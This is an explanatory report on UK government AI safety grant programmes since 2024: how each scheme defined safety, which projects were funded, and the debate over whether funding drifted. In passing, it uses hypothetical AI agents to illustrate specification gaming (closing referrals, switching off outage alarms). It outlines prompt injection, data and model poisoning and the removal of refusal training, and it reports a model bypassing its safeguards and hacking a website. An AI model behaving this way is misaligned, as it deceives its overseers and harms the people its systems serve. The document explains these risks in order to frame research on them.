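# Government AI safety grants since 2024: what they counted as safety research

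## How governments came to fund AI safety research, and how a call defines safety

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies the dangers of advanced AI systems, mainly by testing them, and reports its findings to ministers and officials. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced the first one on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter from his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, to a House of Lords committee. It opened on 2 November and replaced the Frontier AI Taskforce, a temporary team that had spent four months recruiting researchers into government.

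The UK government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, driving basic research on safety, and sharing information among governments, companies and academics. The institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. The grants grew out of the research job, in which ministers wanted the institute to concentrate on work that universities and companies could not or would not do.

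Other governments followed. The United States put an institute inside its National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Canada launched its own in November 2024. By February 2026 the institutes' joint body was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that does not include the word "safety".

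The British institute also dropped "safety" from its name. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had since taken office, renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the work "won't change", but officials added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has over 100 technical staff by its own count.

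AISI has run three grant schemes for outside researchers. Donelan announced the first at a summit in Seoul (UK government, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*). It opened five months later, under a new government (UK government, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*). The second came three weeks after the renaming (UK government, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*), and the third came that summer (UK government, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

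| Scheme | Announced | Opened | Sum announced | Usual ceiling per grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | 22 May 2024 | 15 October 2024 | up to £8.5 million, with £4 million in the first phase | £200,000 |
| Challenge Fund | 5 March 2025 | 5 March 2025 | £5 million | £200,000 |
| Alignment Project | 30 July 2025 | 30 July 2025 | over £15 million | £1 million |

Funders promised these sums at launch, and actual spending may differ. The last sum is not all British public money, because companies, charities and the Canadian government backed the Alignment Project alongside AISI.

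### The vocabulary, in one hospital

Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision) access to its patient records. The agent summarises notes, drafts discharge letters and books follow-up appointments. Nearly every kind of research that AISI funds could apply to this system.

*The Alignment Project*, an AI Security Institute notice on the UK government's grants portal, made control and alignment its priority questions, with control listed first. Alignment is research on building AI systems that do not attempt harmful actions and that act as their developers or users intend. Control is research on preventing harm from a system even if it attempts harmful actions. For example, an AI agent told to shorten a waiting list might discover that closing old referrals reduces the number faster than booking appointments. An alignment researcher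 would look for a way to train the agent so that it has no tendency to take this shortcut. A control researcher would assume that the training may have failed, and would take away the agent's power to delete referrals, have a second model read its actions as they happen, and hold anything irreversible until a clerk approves it.

Sometimes the agent causes harm by doing exactly what its user wants. For example, a criminal with a stolen login might ask it to find and copy the psychiatric notes of well-known patients. This is misuse, or harm done by people who use an AI system for malicious ends. Researchers who study misuse would want to know how much more the criminal could do with the agent than without it. Safeguards are technical measures that stop people from using a model for harm. Here they might include training the model to refuse bulk requests for sensitive files, or adding a filter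 that blocks the output and locks the account.

Evaluation means testing what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator would set the agent to work in a mock hospital with invented patients, then count how often it opens files it has no reason to open, or how many attempts are needed to persuade it to do something it has refused to do. Evaluators don't fix the problems they find, but other researchers can use the counts to check whether their methods work.

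Societal resilience is the ability of institutions, sectors and infrastructure to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. A resilience researcher can leave the AI agent unchanged and might ask whether hospital wards can run on paper for a day, whether pharmacists still catch a wrong dose once they are used to trusting the machine, and whether forty hospitals with the same supplier would all fail in the same hour. The AI Security Institute uses "systemic AI safety" for protecting the societal systems and infrastructure into which AI is deployed. It contrasts this with model safety, which covers making the models themselves safer or measuring how dangerous they are. The institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* uses cyber-attack as an example, in which one team measures how far a model can help an attacker, while another studies how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to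 the attack and how to make it less so.

These terms overlap, and some of the disagreement about public money comes from where people draw the lines between them. *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an international statement of research priorities by Song, Xue and colleagues, placed "societal resilience research" in its chapter on control. AISI's 2025 research agenda, as the law firm Burges Salmon summarised it in *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*, used one heading for both misuse that escalates out of control and systems that act harmfully without human oversight. Evaluation is the hardest to place. The founding paper listed four subjects for AISI's early tests, including help for malicious actors, effects on society, and loss of control, so a test of whether a model can write working attack code is evaluation by method and misuse by subject. A count that separates evaluation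 from misuse has to assign that test to one of them, and the choice can change the total.

### Four places where a programme defines safety

Each scheme defines "safety" at least four times over, usually in the words of different people.

The minister's announcement comes first and has the most readers. Officials promised new ground in "AI safety testing" in the headline of the May 2024 press release, then explained underneath that the money was for society's resilience to AI. Their example of a suitable project could be done without testing a model, since it involved curbing fake images by intervening on the platforms that spread them rather than the models that generate them.

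The next part of a call is the scope statement, which defines the research that is eligible. For the same scheme, it appeared in the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a set of questions and answers for applicants. The document invited studies of how frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) could expose weaknesses in societal systems over the next two to five years, new data on the problem, and trials of interventions that build resilience. It called this scope "deliberately broad". The scope covered many sectors, from education and the media to law and health, but did not obviously include research on new methods for training honest models.

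Assessment criteria and eligibility rules narrow the field further. The lead on a Systemic grant had to work for an eligible organisation in the UK, and no more than 30% of the money could go to partners abroad. Outside reviewers scored the proposals, but AISI made the final decision and could pick part of the shortlist at random. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the Challenge Fund was open to universities and non-profits anywhere in the world but not to companies, sought research that would not happen without the grant, and paid monthly in arrears. Companies could apply to the Alignment Project, on additional terms. None of these rules specifies a research topic, but they probably affect which topics win funding. For instance, a good deal of alignment research happens in small non-profits, and one without reserves may struggle to pay salaries while it waits for the grant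 money.

The list of awards comes last, with 20 projects under the Systemic grants and 60 in the Alignment Project's first round. It is the best evidence of what a programme funded but weaker evidence of what the funder wanted, because AISI could only choose among the proposals it received.

The four can disagree without anyone acting in bad faith. Ministers address voters and investors, and all the press releases for these schemes tie safety to public trust, adoption or growth. The people who write scope statements address researchers. Awards are signed months later and, in the case of the Systemic grants, after an election. The Challenge Fund's descriptions differed most at the outset. Its press release opened with national security and misuse, and further down AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, named alignment and human oversight as two of the key open questions. ResearchConnect's listing for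 grant-seekers, *AISI Challenge Fund*, gave the priority areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* page described the eligible scope only as a wide range of projects contributing to "safe AI development". Classifying the fund by its headline would put all £5 million under misuse and security, even though two of the four listed priority areas are alignment and control.

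### Grants, contracts, prizes and staff

A grant pays for work that the applicant has proposed. The funder sets the field and the conditions, but the project belongs to the researcher. Under the Systemic scheme, for example, grantees keep their intellectual property on condition that they make every reasonable effort to spread the results and to release any software under an open-source licence. With a procurement contract, the government decides what it needs, such as a set of test questions on virology, and buys it from a supplier. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's portal for public contracts, also lists grants. It lists the Challenge Fund as an opportunity worth £50,000 to £200,000, and only the entry "Other: GRANT" under procedure type identifies it as a grant.

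Prizes and bounties pay for results after they are achieved. A prize goes to whoever best meets a published goal, and a bounty goes to anyone who finds a particular kind of fault, such as a way round a model's safeguards. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade body techUK, lists several funding instruments in the October 2026 Budget: £80 million for research and development procurement, £15 million for an AI challenge prize that begins with healthcare, and another £120 million for AISI. The same Budget contained a £25 million "AI and Cyber Security Challenge Fund", reported in Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). That fund belongs to a national cyber-defence programme and is separate from AISI's Challenge Fund.

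Research by an institute's own staff never appears in lists of awards. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has an alignment team with its own research agenda. In two weeks of spring 2026, AISI published work on whether models would sabotage safety research, how the phrasing of a question makes a model more sycophantic, and which conditions change a model's behaviour. The extra £120 million for AISI is about four times the announced value of all three grant schemes together. AISI also tests the most powerful models before their release, as The Straits Times noted in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A count of grants alone would therefore miss much of the British state's work on evaluation and some of its alignment research.

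### The drift claim

Some claim that since 2024 governments have moved their safety funding away from alignment, control and evaluation, and towards work on societal resilience and misuse.

The renaming did much to make a change of direction seem plausible, but not all the critics in February 2025 were describing this shift. The trade paper Computing, in *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, expected AISI to turn to cybersecurity and crime. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) saw the change as a turn towards defence and national security. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that AISI would now pay too little attention to society, neglecting inequality, jobs and bias. The Alignment Project followed five months later, and Transformer, in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment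 project*, saw it as another official endorsement of alignment as a legitimate and urgent problem.

Whether the share of public money for alignment, control and evaluation fell after 2024, and the share for resilience and misuse rose, depends on the starting point and on what one counts. According to the UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), AISI had concentrated on the models themselves before its first grants. Those grants were for resilience, and ministers presented the scheme as a broadening of the institute's remit. The scheme was a step away from models if one counts from the institute's whole programme in 2023. But if one counts only grants, the series starts with that scheme, and the largest one after it was for alignment and control.

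The other part of the question is about value, and spending records can't answer it. Someone who thinks the most serious danger is a system that escapes human control will see hospital contingency plans as taking money from the main problem. Others, who expect flawed models to spread whatever researchers achieve, will want hospitals to be ready. A third view, in AISI's founding paper, is that the state should pay for what others leave undone. On that view, the right division depends less on which danger is worst than on what companies and charities already fund.

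## Systemic safety: protecting society instead of changing models

AISI's first grants, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, funded research on hospitals, courts, councils and workplaces. Applicants could propose almost anything that might help society cope with AI, as long as the work did not involve changing the models themselves. A few of the funded projects are hard to reconcile with that rule.

In its Q&A for applicants, AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, defined systemic AI safety as protecting whole societies, and the infrastructure they depend on, from the current and future dangers of deploying AI. It contrasted this with model safety, such as testing a model for harmful capabilities or developing technical fixes to reduce the risk. AISI did not rank one above the other. Its staff were already testing models, and it wanted the grants to extend its work into an area where it would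 rely on outside experts.

The definition depends on where researchers intervene, so the research can address any kind of danger. A systemic grant could cover forged videos, trading programs that fail without warning or AI agents that ignore their instructions, provided that the researcher works on protecting the newsroom, the market or the employer. Systemic safety therefore overlaps with misuse and, in principle, with loss of control. For example, a project that helps a police force withstand AI-written rumours is research on both misuse and systemic safety.

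AISI had two goals that gave it good reason to define its scope loosely. One was to "crowdsource" ideas about which challenges AI would pose for societal systems, how to measure them and which to tackle first. The other was to build a community of researchers, including groups that AISI had overlooked or underestimated.

### The misinformation test

AISI used the example of AI-generated misinformation to show applicants where the boundary lay in *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, a companion document to the call. Research on ways to fine-tune a model (train a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) so that its output became more factual would be out of scope, but research on ways to build users' trust in legitimate digital content, even while AI output often remained unreliable, would be in scope.

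If a chatbot gets one medical question in ten wrong, one team might train it on correct answers to the questions it failed and cut the error rate to one in fifty. Another team might leave the chatbot unchanged and test whether patients make better decisions when the health service marks its own web pages with a seal that forgers can't copy. Only the second team could win a systemic grant, though the first may well prevent more harm.

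The rule is easy to apply when research either changes a model or protects society, but much harder to apply to AI tools that protect people from AI, which can do both. For example, a team might train a model to spot false claims and offer it to readers as a fact-checker. The rule excludes fine-tuning a model for accuracy but includes helping readers decide what to trust. Measurement studies can be hard to classify for a similar reason, since a study of how often a legal chatbot misleads its users provides information about both the chatbot and the users.

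AISI's example of a good problem statement was about how to classify and monitor people's reliance on legal and medical chatbots. AISI wrote that existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) show whether a model can answer medical or legal questions, but that data on how people use the answers are scarce and no sector has an agreed measure of how much reliance is appropriate. This is research on users, although researchers will also learn a good deal about the models from it.

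The call's horizon of two to five years also narrowed the field. AISI was open to a range of plausible assumptions about that period, for example that models would take more actions on their users' behalf, produce better audio and video, and interact with one another more often. It was "less interested in highly advanced capabilities that may take much longer to develop", so a proposal to prepare the country for machines far more capable than people would have been hard to fit within the call. The limit concerned timing, though, and events that an applicant in 2024 might reasonably have associated with highly advanced capabilities were reported two years after the call opened. In October 2026, The Straits Times carried an agency report that governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. According to the same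 report, an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website.

AISI's suggested topics dealt more directly with AI models than its test case did. It listed five cross-cutting problems and ten sectors, including emergency services, food, water and energy. Many of the questions were about institutions, such as how insurers might price an AI failure that is rare but enormous. Others were about how AI systems behave. Under infrastructure for AI agents, AISI asked how situational awareness (a model's understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is running in) and self-modification would affect how agents deal with one another, and how researchers could test theories of collusion between AI systems. For the health sector, it suggested AI tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA, and for communications, AI systems that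 detect cyber-attacks. Applicants could therefore build models, although they couldn't ask for money to make existing ones more truthful.

### Where the term came from

AISI credited two older bodies of research. One was safety science within engineering, where "system safety" has a long history. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the discipline, defines it as managing hazards, from identifying them to eliminating or controlling them, through analysis, design and management procedures. Her definition appears in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the *International AI Safety Report* from within this tradition.

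For the engineering side, AISI cited *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which applies Leveson's lessons to AI. One of them is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe's example is predictive policing, in which a model forecasts where crime will occur. Engineers can adjust the model until its output passes a mathematical test of fairness. But if officers already patrol certain neighbourhoods more heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and the arrest records will go into the data for the next version of the model. The unfairness comes from the loop between the model and the police force, so changing the model alone can't remove it. For this reason, safety engineers call safety an emergent property. It belongs to the whole arrangement of machines, people and rules, so engineers can't find it by inspecting a single component.

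The argument supports AISI's interest in hospitals and markets, but not its exclusion of models. Dobbe claims that design choices about the model *alone* cannot make a system safe. He discusses a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on "Autopilot" drove into a lorry crossing the road. American investigators found that the car's design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods, and that its automated control system could not identify a crossing lorry. Dobbe draws on both findings to suggest that the manufacturer could prevent long inattention, restrict the vision system to roads where its errors can't kill, or rebuild it so that it detects lorries. The last of these remedies would be out of scope under the rule in AISI's test case. A safety engineer analyses the hazard before deciding which part of the system to change, but AISI's applicants had to rule out changing the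 model before they began.

The other tradition was sociotechnical research, which studies technology together with the people and institutions that use it. AISI cited a 2023 paper by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* proposed evaluating AI in three layers and illustrated each with misinformation, which was also the subject of AISI's test case. At the capability layer, evaluators ask how likely the system is to produce false statements. At the human interaction layer, they ask whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is using the system and whether the application labels synthetic content. At the systemic impact layer, they look for effects on public trust and shared knowledge, which depend partly on whether a society has institutions that check facts.

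Weidinger and colleagues wrote that a comprehensive evaluation needs all three layers and that the boundaries between them are gradual. For instance, an expert who tries to trick a model into dangerous behaviour is testing its capability, but the effort required also shows how difficult it would be for an ordinary malicious user. AISI used their work as a source but drew a line between the layers for funding purposes.

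The best defence of excluding model-level work comes from the same paper. Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations known to them up to 10 October 2023 and found that most dealt with capability, while few studied human interaction or systemic impact. Companies were testing their models before release, and AISI was testing them too, so a small fund would have achieved less by adding another team to that work than by starting work in the neglected areas. The exclusion therefore makes sense as a division of labour. It is harder to defend as a definition of system safety, because both of the traditions that AISI named would include the model.

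Researchers in machine learning (ML), the method behind current AI models, had already used the phrase "systemic safety" for something else. The revised text of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides ML safety into four problems. Robustness means building models that withstand attacks and rare events. Monitoring means detecting malicious use and unexpected behaviour. Alignment means giving models the right objectives. Systemic safety means using ML to make an AI system's surroundings safer, because the system is more likely to fail, or to end up in the wrong hands, if those surroundings are insecure or turbulent.

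Hendrycks and colleagues gave two examples, cybersecurity and government decision-making. An intruder could take control of an AI system by breaking into ordinary software it depends on, and future models might also make hacking easier for people without the skills. They recommended that researchers train models to detect intruders, find vulnerabilities and repair code. On government decision-making, they argued that nuclear weapons are a dependable technology, yet misunderstandings between governments during the Cold War brought the world close to disaster several times. AI forecasting tools might help leaders avoid similar mistakes when they handle powerful AI.

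In this older usage, a researcher uses machine learning to protect the surroundings of AI systems, so that those systems don't fail or come under the wrong control. AISI's usage covers any work that protects society from the effects of AI by means other than changing the model. A training course for union members fits only AISI's definition, while AI for cyber-defence fits both. Hendrycks and colleagues also made systemic safety one of four layers of protection, alongside alignment, and argued that safety requires research on all of them, whereas AISI defined it by contrast with work on models.

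The older paper isn't among the eight works that AISI cited when it opened the scheme, so there is no evidence that AISI took the phrase from it. But the scheme was linked to research on catastrophic risk. Computing's *UK announces £8.5m grant 'to push boundaries of AI safety research'* named Shahar Avin, an AI safety researcher joining AISI on secondment from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. AISI's list of suggested topics also cites his earlier work on which societal systems advanced AI is most likely to affect.

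### From 300 applications to 20 awards

The Labour government supplied most of the detail on the scheme's aims and timetable, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Applicants had six weeks to apply, from 15 October to 26 November 2024. The lead researcher needed a UK employer, but researchers abroad could join as co-leads. Nobody could lead more than one application, although a lead could also be a co-lead on one other.

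The first application form asked for only an approximate budget. The AI Security Institute (AISI) received over 300 applications, according to its announcement of the awards. More than 150 reviewers from outside both AISI and its partner, the national funding agency UK Research and Innovation, narrowed them to 82. AISI had reserved the right to use partial randomisation at this stage, which usually means drawing lots among proposals that reviewers can't separate on merit. AISI did not say in the announcement whether it had done this.

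The shortlisted teams had until 9 January 2025 to send a detailed budget and information about their partners. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, then assessed them on merit and potential impact. AISI made the final selection based on the panel's recommendations and the programme's aims. It chose 20 projects, about one in four of the shortlist and fewer than one in fifteen of the original applicants, and gave each up to £200,000.

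Applicants wrote their proposals before AISI changed its name in February 2025, so the mix of topics can't be a response to the word "security" in the new name. AISI made the final selection, so if a project on the list fits the scope badly, AISI's staff chose it knowing what they had told applicants.

### What the 20 projects study

The table sorts the awards by what the researchers study or try to change. The classification is the author's own, based on project titles and AISI's short summary of the portfolio. "Society" means people, workplaces, professions or public bodies. "AI systems" means the behaviour of the AI itself. "Both" means AI behaviour in one named setting, or in connection with one named harm. "Computing" means the machines and software that run a model.

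| Project | Led from | Subject | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents | The Alan Turing Institute | False content and public disorder | Society |
| Guiding the boots on the ground | Cambridge; Anglia Ruskin | AI in the public sector | Society |
| Evolving Human-AI Competencies | King's College London; Seabot Maritime; Frontier Robotics | Workforce skills | Society |
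| Building a learning infrastructure for systemic AI safety | Nottingham | Investigating AI incidents | Society |
| Work for AI Safety (WAIS) | Queen Mary University of London | Safety skills in the workplace | Society |
| CLIO: Clinical LLM Integration and Oversight | Newtons Tree | Language models in clinics | Society |
| The use of Agentic AI in Judicial Decision-Making | Ulster | Courts | Society |
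| SAFEHAZ | Health and Safety Executive; Emlyn Square | High-hazard industries | Society |
| WearAI | Glasgow; Edinburgh | Smart wearables and privacy | Society |
| AEGIS | Edinburgh | Investment strategies | Society (uncertain) |
| BRA(AI)N | East Anglia; Sussex | Resilience and accountability | Society (uncertain) |
| Towards Trustworthy AI Agents for Information Veracity | Oxford; McGill; Mila | Tools for judging content | Both |
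| Systemic Risk of Using AI-Generated Synthetic Data | Coventry | Data for developing driverless vehicles | Both |
| PRIV-LOC | Southampton; University College London; Queensland University of Technology | Models that locate people from images | Both |
| Strategic Decision-Making and Cooperation among AI Agents | Leeds | Agents in telecom networks | Both |
| The Safety of Operating Systems AI Agents | Oxford | Evaluating and certifying agents | AI systems |
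| Understanding and Improving the Behaviour of AI Agents in Competitive and Cooperative Games | Edinburgh | Agents in games | AI systems |
| Evaluating the Cooperative Behaviour of Systems of Generative Agents | King's College London | Groups of agents | AI systems |
| AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model | Oxford | How AI systems choose | AI systems |
| C3Infer | Imperial College London | Confidential running of models | Computing |

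Eleven of the 20 projects are about society, four are about AI systems, four are about both and one is about computing. Two of the society projects, AEGIS and BRA(AI)N, have uninformative titles, and someone who read the full proposals might classify them differently. The society group matches the call closely. It includes, for example, two projects that can succeed without better models. Nottingham's is about how organisations investigate AI failures and learn from them, and Queen Mary's appears to be the one that AISI described as risk training for union workers.

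### The awards at the edge of the definition

"AI and Hard Choices", led by Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang of Oxford, is the hardest award to reconcile with the scope. Chang is a philosopher known for the idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. Suppose a patient must choose between an operation that promises more years and a drug that promises easier ones. If the two were exactly equal, making the operation slightly less painful would settle the choice in its favour. Many patients would still be undecided, which suggests that they never regarded the options as equal. A program that gives every option a single score can't represent parity, because it has to rank one option higher or declare a tie. A program that could represent parity could hand the choice back to the patient.

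This research may be valuable, but it is about how a machine should make decisions. In what seems to be its summary of the project, AISI describes improving AI decision theory so that systems make "safer and more aligned choices". By AISI's own wording, that is alignment. It aims to change the AI system, whereas the call was for work on protecting society.

The Oxford project on operating-system agents is nearly as hard to classify. Such an agent works a computer much as a person does, opening files, clicking on buttons and sending messages. The project's title includes "Formulations, Evaluations, and Certification", and evaluating what an AI system can do was one of the two examples that AISI gave of model safety. In favour of the award, an agent combines a model with permissions, tools and access to somebody's files, and a certificate might cover the whole arrangement. AISI placed the project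 under the heading of securing AI infrastructure. That reading is possible, but testing whether an agent behaves safely is similar to the work of AISI's own evaluation staff.

Projects on groups of agents fit the "systemic" label better. Suppose two shops each hand their pricing to an AI agent. Each agent behaves well when its maker tests it alone, but together they learn that prices stay high if neither undercuts the other. Nobody conspired and neither model is faulty, so testing either one alone would not reveal the problem. This is an emergent property in Dobbe's sense. AISI had asked for this kind of research in its examples and in its post opening the scheme, where it wanted to know what risks could arise when models met "in the wild". The King's College project evaluates cooperation among agents, and the Leeds project studies it in telecom networks. Only Edinburgh's title includes the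 word "improving", which suggests that its researchers would also change how the agents behave.

C3Infer, a project at Imperial College, works on confidential inference, which means running a trained model so that the owner of the computer can't read the user's data or copy the model. A hospital could then send patient notes to a model on somebody else's machine without exposing them. The researchers leave the model as it is, so the project passes the misinformation test. But they don't study a weakness in society, except in the broad sense that society depends on secure computers. The project comes close to the older meaning of systemic safety, since Hendrycks and colleagues worried that some AI systems would be unsuitable to spread and would need secure machines to run on. The fit is only partial, because they wanted researchers to use machine learning to improve security, while C3Infer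 seems to use security techniques to protect a model and its users' data.

Some of the work funded as systemic safety was therefore model-level. Of the scheme's 20 awards, one is clearly model-level, another probably is, and two more are if the behaviour of several agents together counts as a property of models. Counting the whole scheme as resilience overstates the resilience total by one to four awards, or by more if each mixed project counts as half.

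The AI Security Institute's (AISI) own wording may have contributed. Its post opening the scheme defined the field and then listed priority areas, including "evaluations of dangerous capabilities and safeguards". The next sentence announced an expansion into systemic impact, so the list was probably meant to describe AISI's existing work, but an applicant could have read it as an invitation to propose evaluations. After the awards, AISI said one of the programme's aims was to develop methods to ensure that AI systems "operate safely and predictably at scale". That description would cover both the Oxford agents project and the fine-tuning project that AISI had given applicants as an example of what it wouldn't fund.

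### Results and the missing second phase

AISI planned these awards as a first step. In May 2024 the UK government expected to make about 20 exploratory or proof-of-concept grants and then invite bids for more substantial proposals. When the scheme opened that October, the government promised that the rest of the £8.5 million would become available "in due course". C2D3, a data-science centre at Cambridge, describes the awards as 12-month seed grants in its notice *AI Safety Institute*.

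AISI's main criteria for success were that the first phase should identify promising directions for larger grants in the second, and that grantees and others should come to share an understanding of what systemic AI safety is. Programme officers would keep in regular contact with the teams, and grantees had to present work in progress at regular meetings. By these criteria, a project could have served its purpose by showing that a line of research was a dead end, provided someone was going to use that finding to choose the next round of grants.

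No second call appears to have opened by late October 2026. AISI's grants page from late spring 2025 describes the 20 projects as under way and the application window as closed, and lists the scheme's objectives in the past tense. The label "Phase 1" was still in use that summer, when AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* included a question about whether unsuccessful applicants from the "Systemic Safety Phase 1 programme" could reuse their proposals for the new alignment fund. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round of grants, but for alignment. The agency report in The Straits Times on the AI safety package in the October 2026 Budget mentions no systemic grants.

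*UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (Werner, 2024), an article on the website of the AI auditing company BABL AI, contradicts this. An update dated September 2025 says that the department confirmed a second phase in July 2025, worth between £4 million and £4.5 million, with a call in October and decisions by early 2026. Werner cites no document for this, and no official notice of the October call has come to light. Other parts of the update also look unreliable. It says that researchers from the United States and Canada co-led some projects, but AISI's list of awards has partners in Canada and Australia and none in the United States. It also says that first-round findings went into an AISI publication in summer 2025, which would be only a few months after the projects began.

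The £4 million for the first phase is enough for 20 grants at the maximum of £200,000. Unless AISI has made further awards without a public call, it has committed at most £4 million, less than half of what Donelan announced in Seoul.

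## Misuse and security: the Challenge Fund and later UK spending

AISI's second scheme, the Challenge Fund, dropped the rule that had kept most work on models out of the Systemic grants. Applicants could now propose research on alignment and control as well as on misuse and societal resilience. The fund was the first to open after "security" replaced "safety" in the institute's name, and ministers presented it as a security programme. British funders have used "security" in at least four ways, so how much the new name changed depends on which meaning is intended.

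### What "security" can mean in a call

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to schedule repairs and write some of its substation software. Security in this case means preventing misuse, such as a contractor with a grudge asking the agent how to black out a city.

An outsider might attack the agent itself by hiding an instruction in a maintenance report, so that the agent sends him the network plans when it reads the report. In this case the company's staff have done nothing wrong, and the AI system needs protecting. Defence researchers often use "AI security" to mean this kind of protection. The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence and Security Grand Challenge AI Security Call for Proposals 2024* (2024) sought outside experts for three- to six-month projects on model security, data security and "learning security", which presumably means protecting the training process. It also covered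 broader cybersecurity and the analysis of safeguards, but most of its headings were about protecting AI systems from people.

The electricity company would have a security problem even if it used no AI, because criminals could use somebody else's model to find flaws in its software. Security in this sense, also called societal resilience, means substations that withstand an attack and engineers who can restore the power by hand.

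Harm may also occur without an attacker. If managers tell the agent to reduce the number of recorded outages, it might switch off the alarms that record them. The AI Security Institute counts this kind of harm as a security matter too. Its *Our priority research areas*, written for the Alignment Project, covers how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that pose "risks to our collective security". Alignment is security research under this usage, but under the other three an alignment researcher would have little reason to apply to a security fund.

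### The reasons for the new name

Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, days after an international AI summit in Paris. The UK government said the new name reflected AISI's focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these examples involve people deliberately misusing AI. The announcement gave no example of an AI system causing harm on its own and did not mention alignment.

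Ten days later Kyle gave the same examples in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus (DSIT, 2025). Kyle added an economic reason in a written statement to both houses on the same day (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He wanted to build one of the world's largest clusters of AI companies, and argued that this would be impossible unless the government could reduce the risks.

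Hogarth, AISI's chair, said the institute had focused on security from the start. If he and Kyle were right, the new name described existing work, but the announcement also included some changes. AISI set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and one of its first subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on the risks of frontier AI, and draw on the expertise of the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

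It's hard to say how much work AISI gave up by not focusing on bias or freedom of speech. Its founding paper listed effects on society among the subjects for its early tests, but the announcement did not name any project that would close.

Under its old name, AISI ran only one grant scheme, which excluded technical fixes to models. AISI first invited outside researchers to apply for alignment grants three weeks after "safety" was removed from its name. This sequence fits poorly with the view that the renaming made alignment a lower priority.

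### The Challenge Fund's four priorities

The fund offered £5 million to universities and non-profits worldwide, enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant of £200,000 or 100 at the minimum of £50,000. The guide for applicants set four priorities, which UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* summarised as safeguards against misuse, ways of designing and testing control protocols, making AI systems pursue what people intend, and more resilient infrastructure.

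The AI Security Institute (AISI) described three of these at more length in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, a post that also advertised the fund. It defined safeguards, one of the priorities, as technical measures against attackers who misuse AI to cause large-scale harm and attackers who disrupt AI systems to damage critical systems.

Defending against the contractor is easiest when a company hosts the model, meaning that the model runs on computers that the company controls. AISI listed four kinds of protection for hosted models:

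- Model-level safeguards are built into the model, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests.
- System-level safeguards surround the model, such as a monitor that checks conversations as they happen.
- Access safeguards determine who can use what, so that a vetted laboratory might get a more capable or less restricted version than the public.
- Maintenance safeguards let the company fix a weakness quickly once somebody finds it.

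AISI also wanted research on misuse outside the ordinary chat window, such as an employee abusing inside access or a customer using a company's fine-tuning service to undo a model's safety training.

Most of these protections disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run a private copy, and the developer can't monitor their conversations, close their accounts or make them install a fix. The model still has its refusal training, but users can remove it with further training, and attackers can study the model's inner workings to plan their attacks. AISI asked for new methods of preventing misuse of such models, or of making society more resilient to it. In this one case, AISI treated resilience as an alternative to a safeguard that may not be possible.

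The outsider has three main methods. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into something the model reads while working, like the maintenance report in the example. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the weights directly. AISI warned that any of these could let an attacker direct an otherwise harmless system, and that an agent might then leak sensitive information or do much greater damage.

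Control protocols are meant to address a weakness in all these measures. AISI's staff wrote that safeguards against misuse "are not designed to resist intentional subversion by misaligned AIs". For example, the electricity company could have an excellent filter for criminal requests that does nothing about an agent hiding its own mistakes. AISI believed that control protocols would also stop working reliably beyond some level of AI capability, because human auditors could no longer keep up, and it gave this as its reason for funding alignment.

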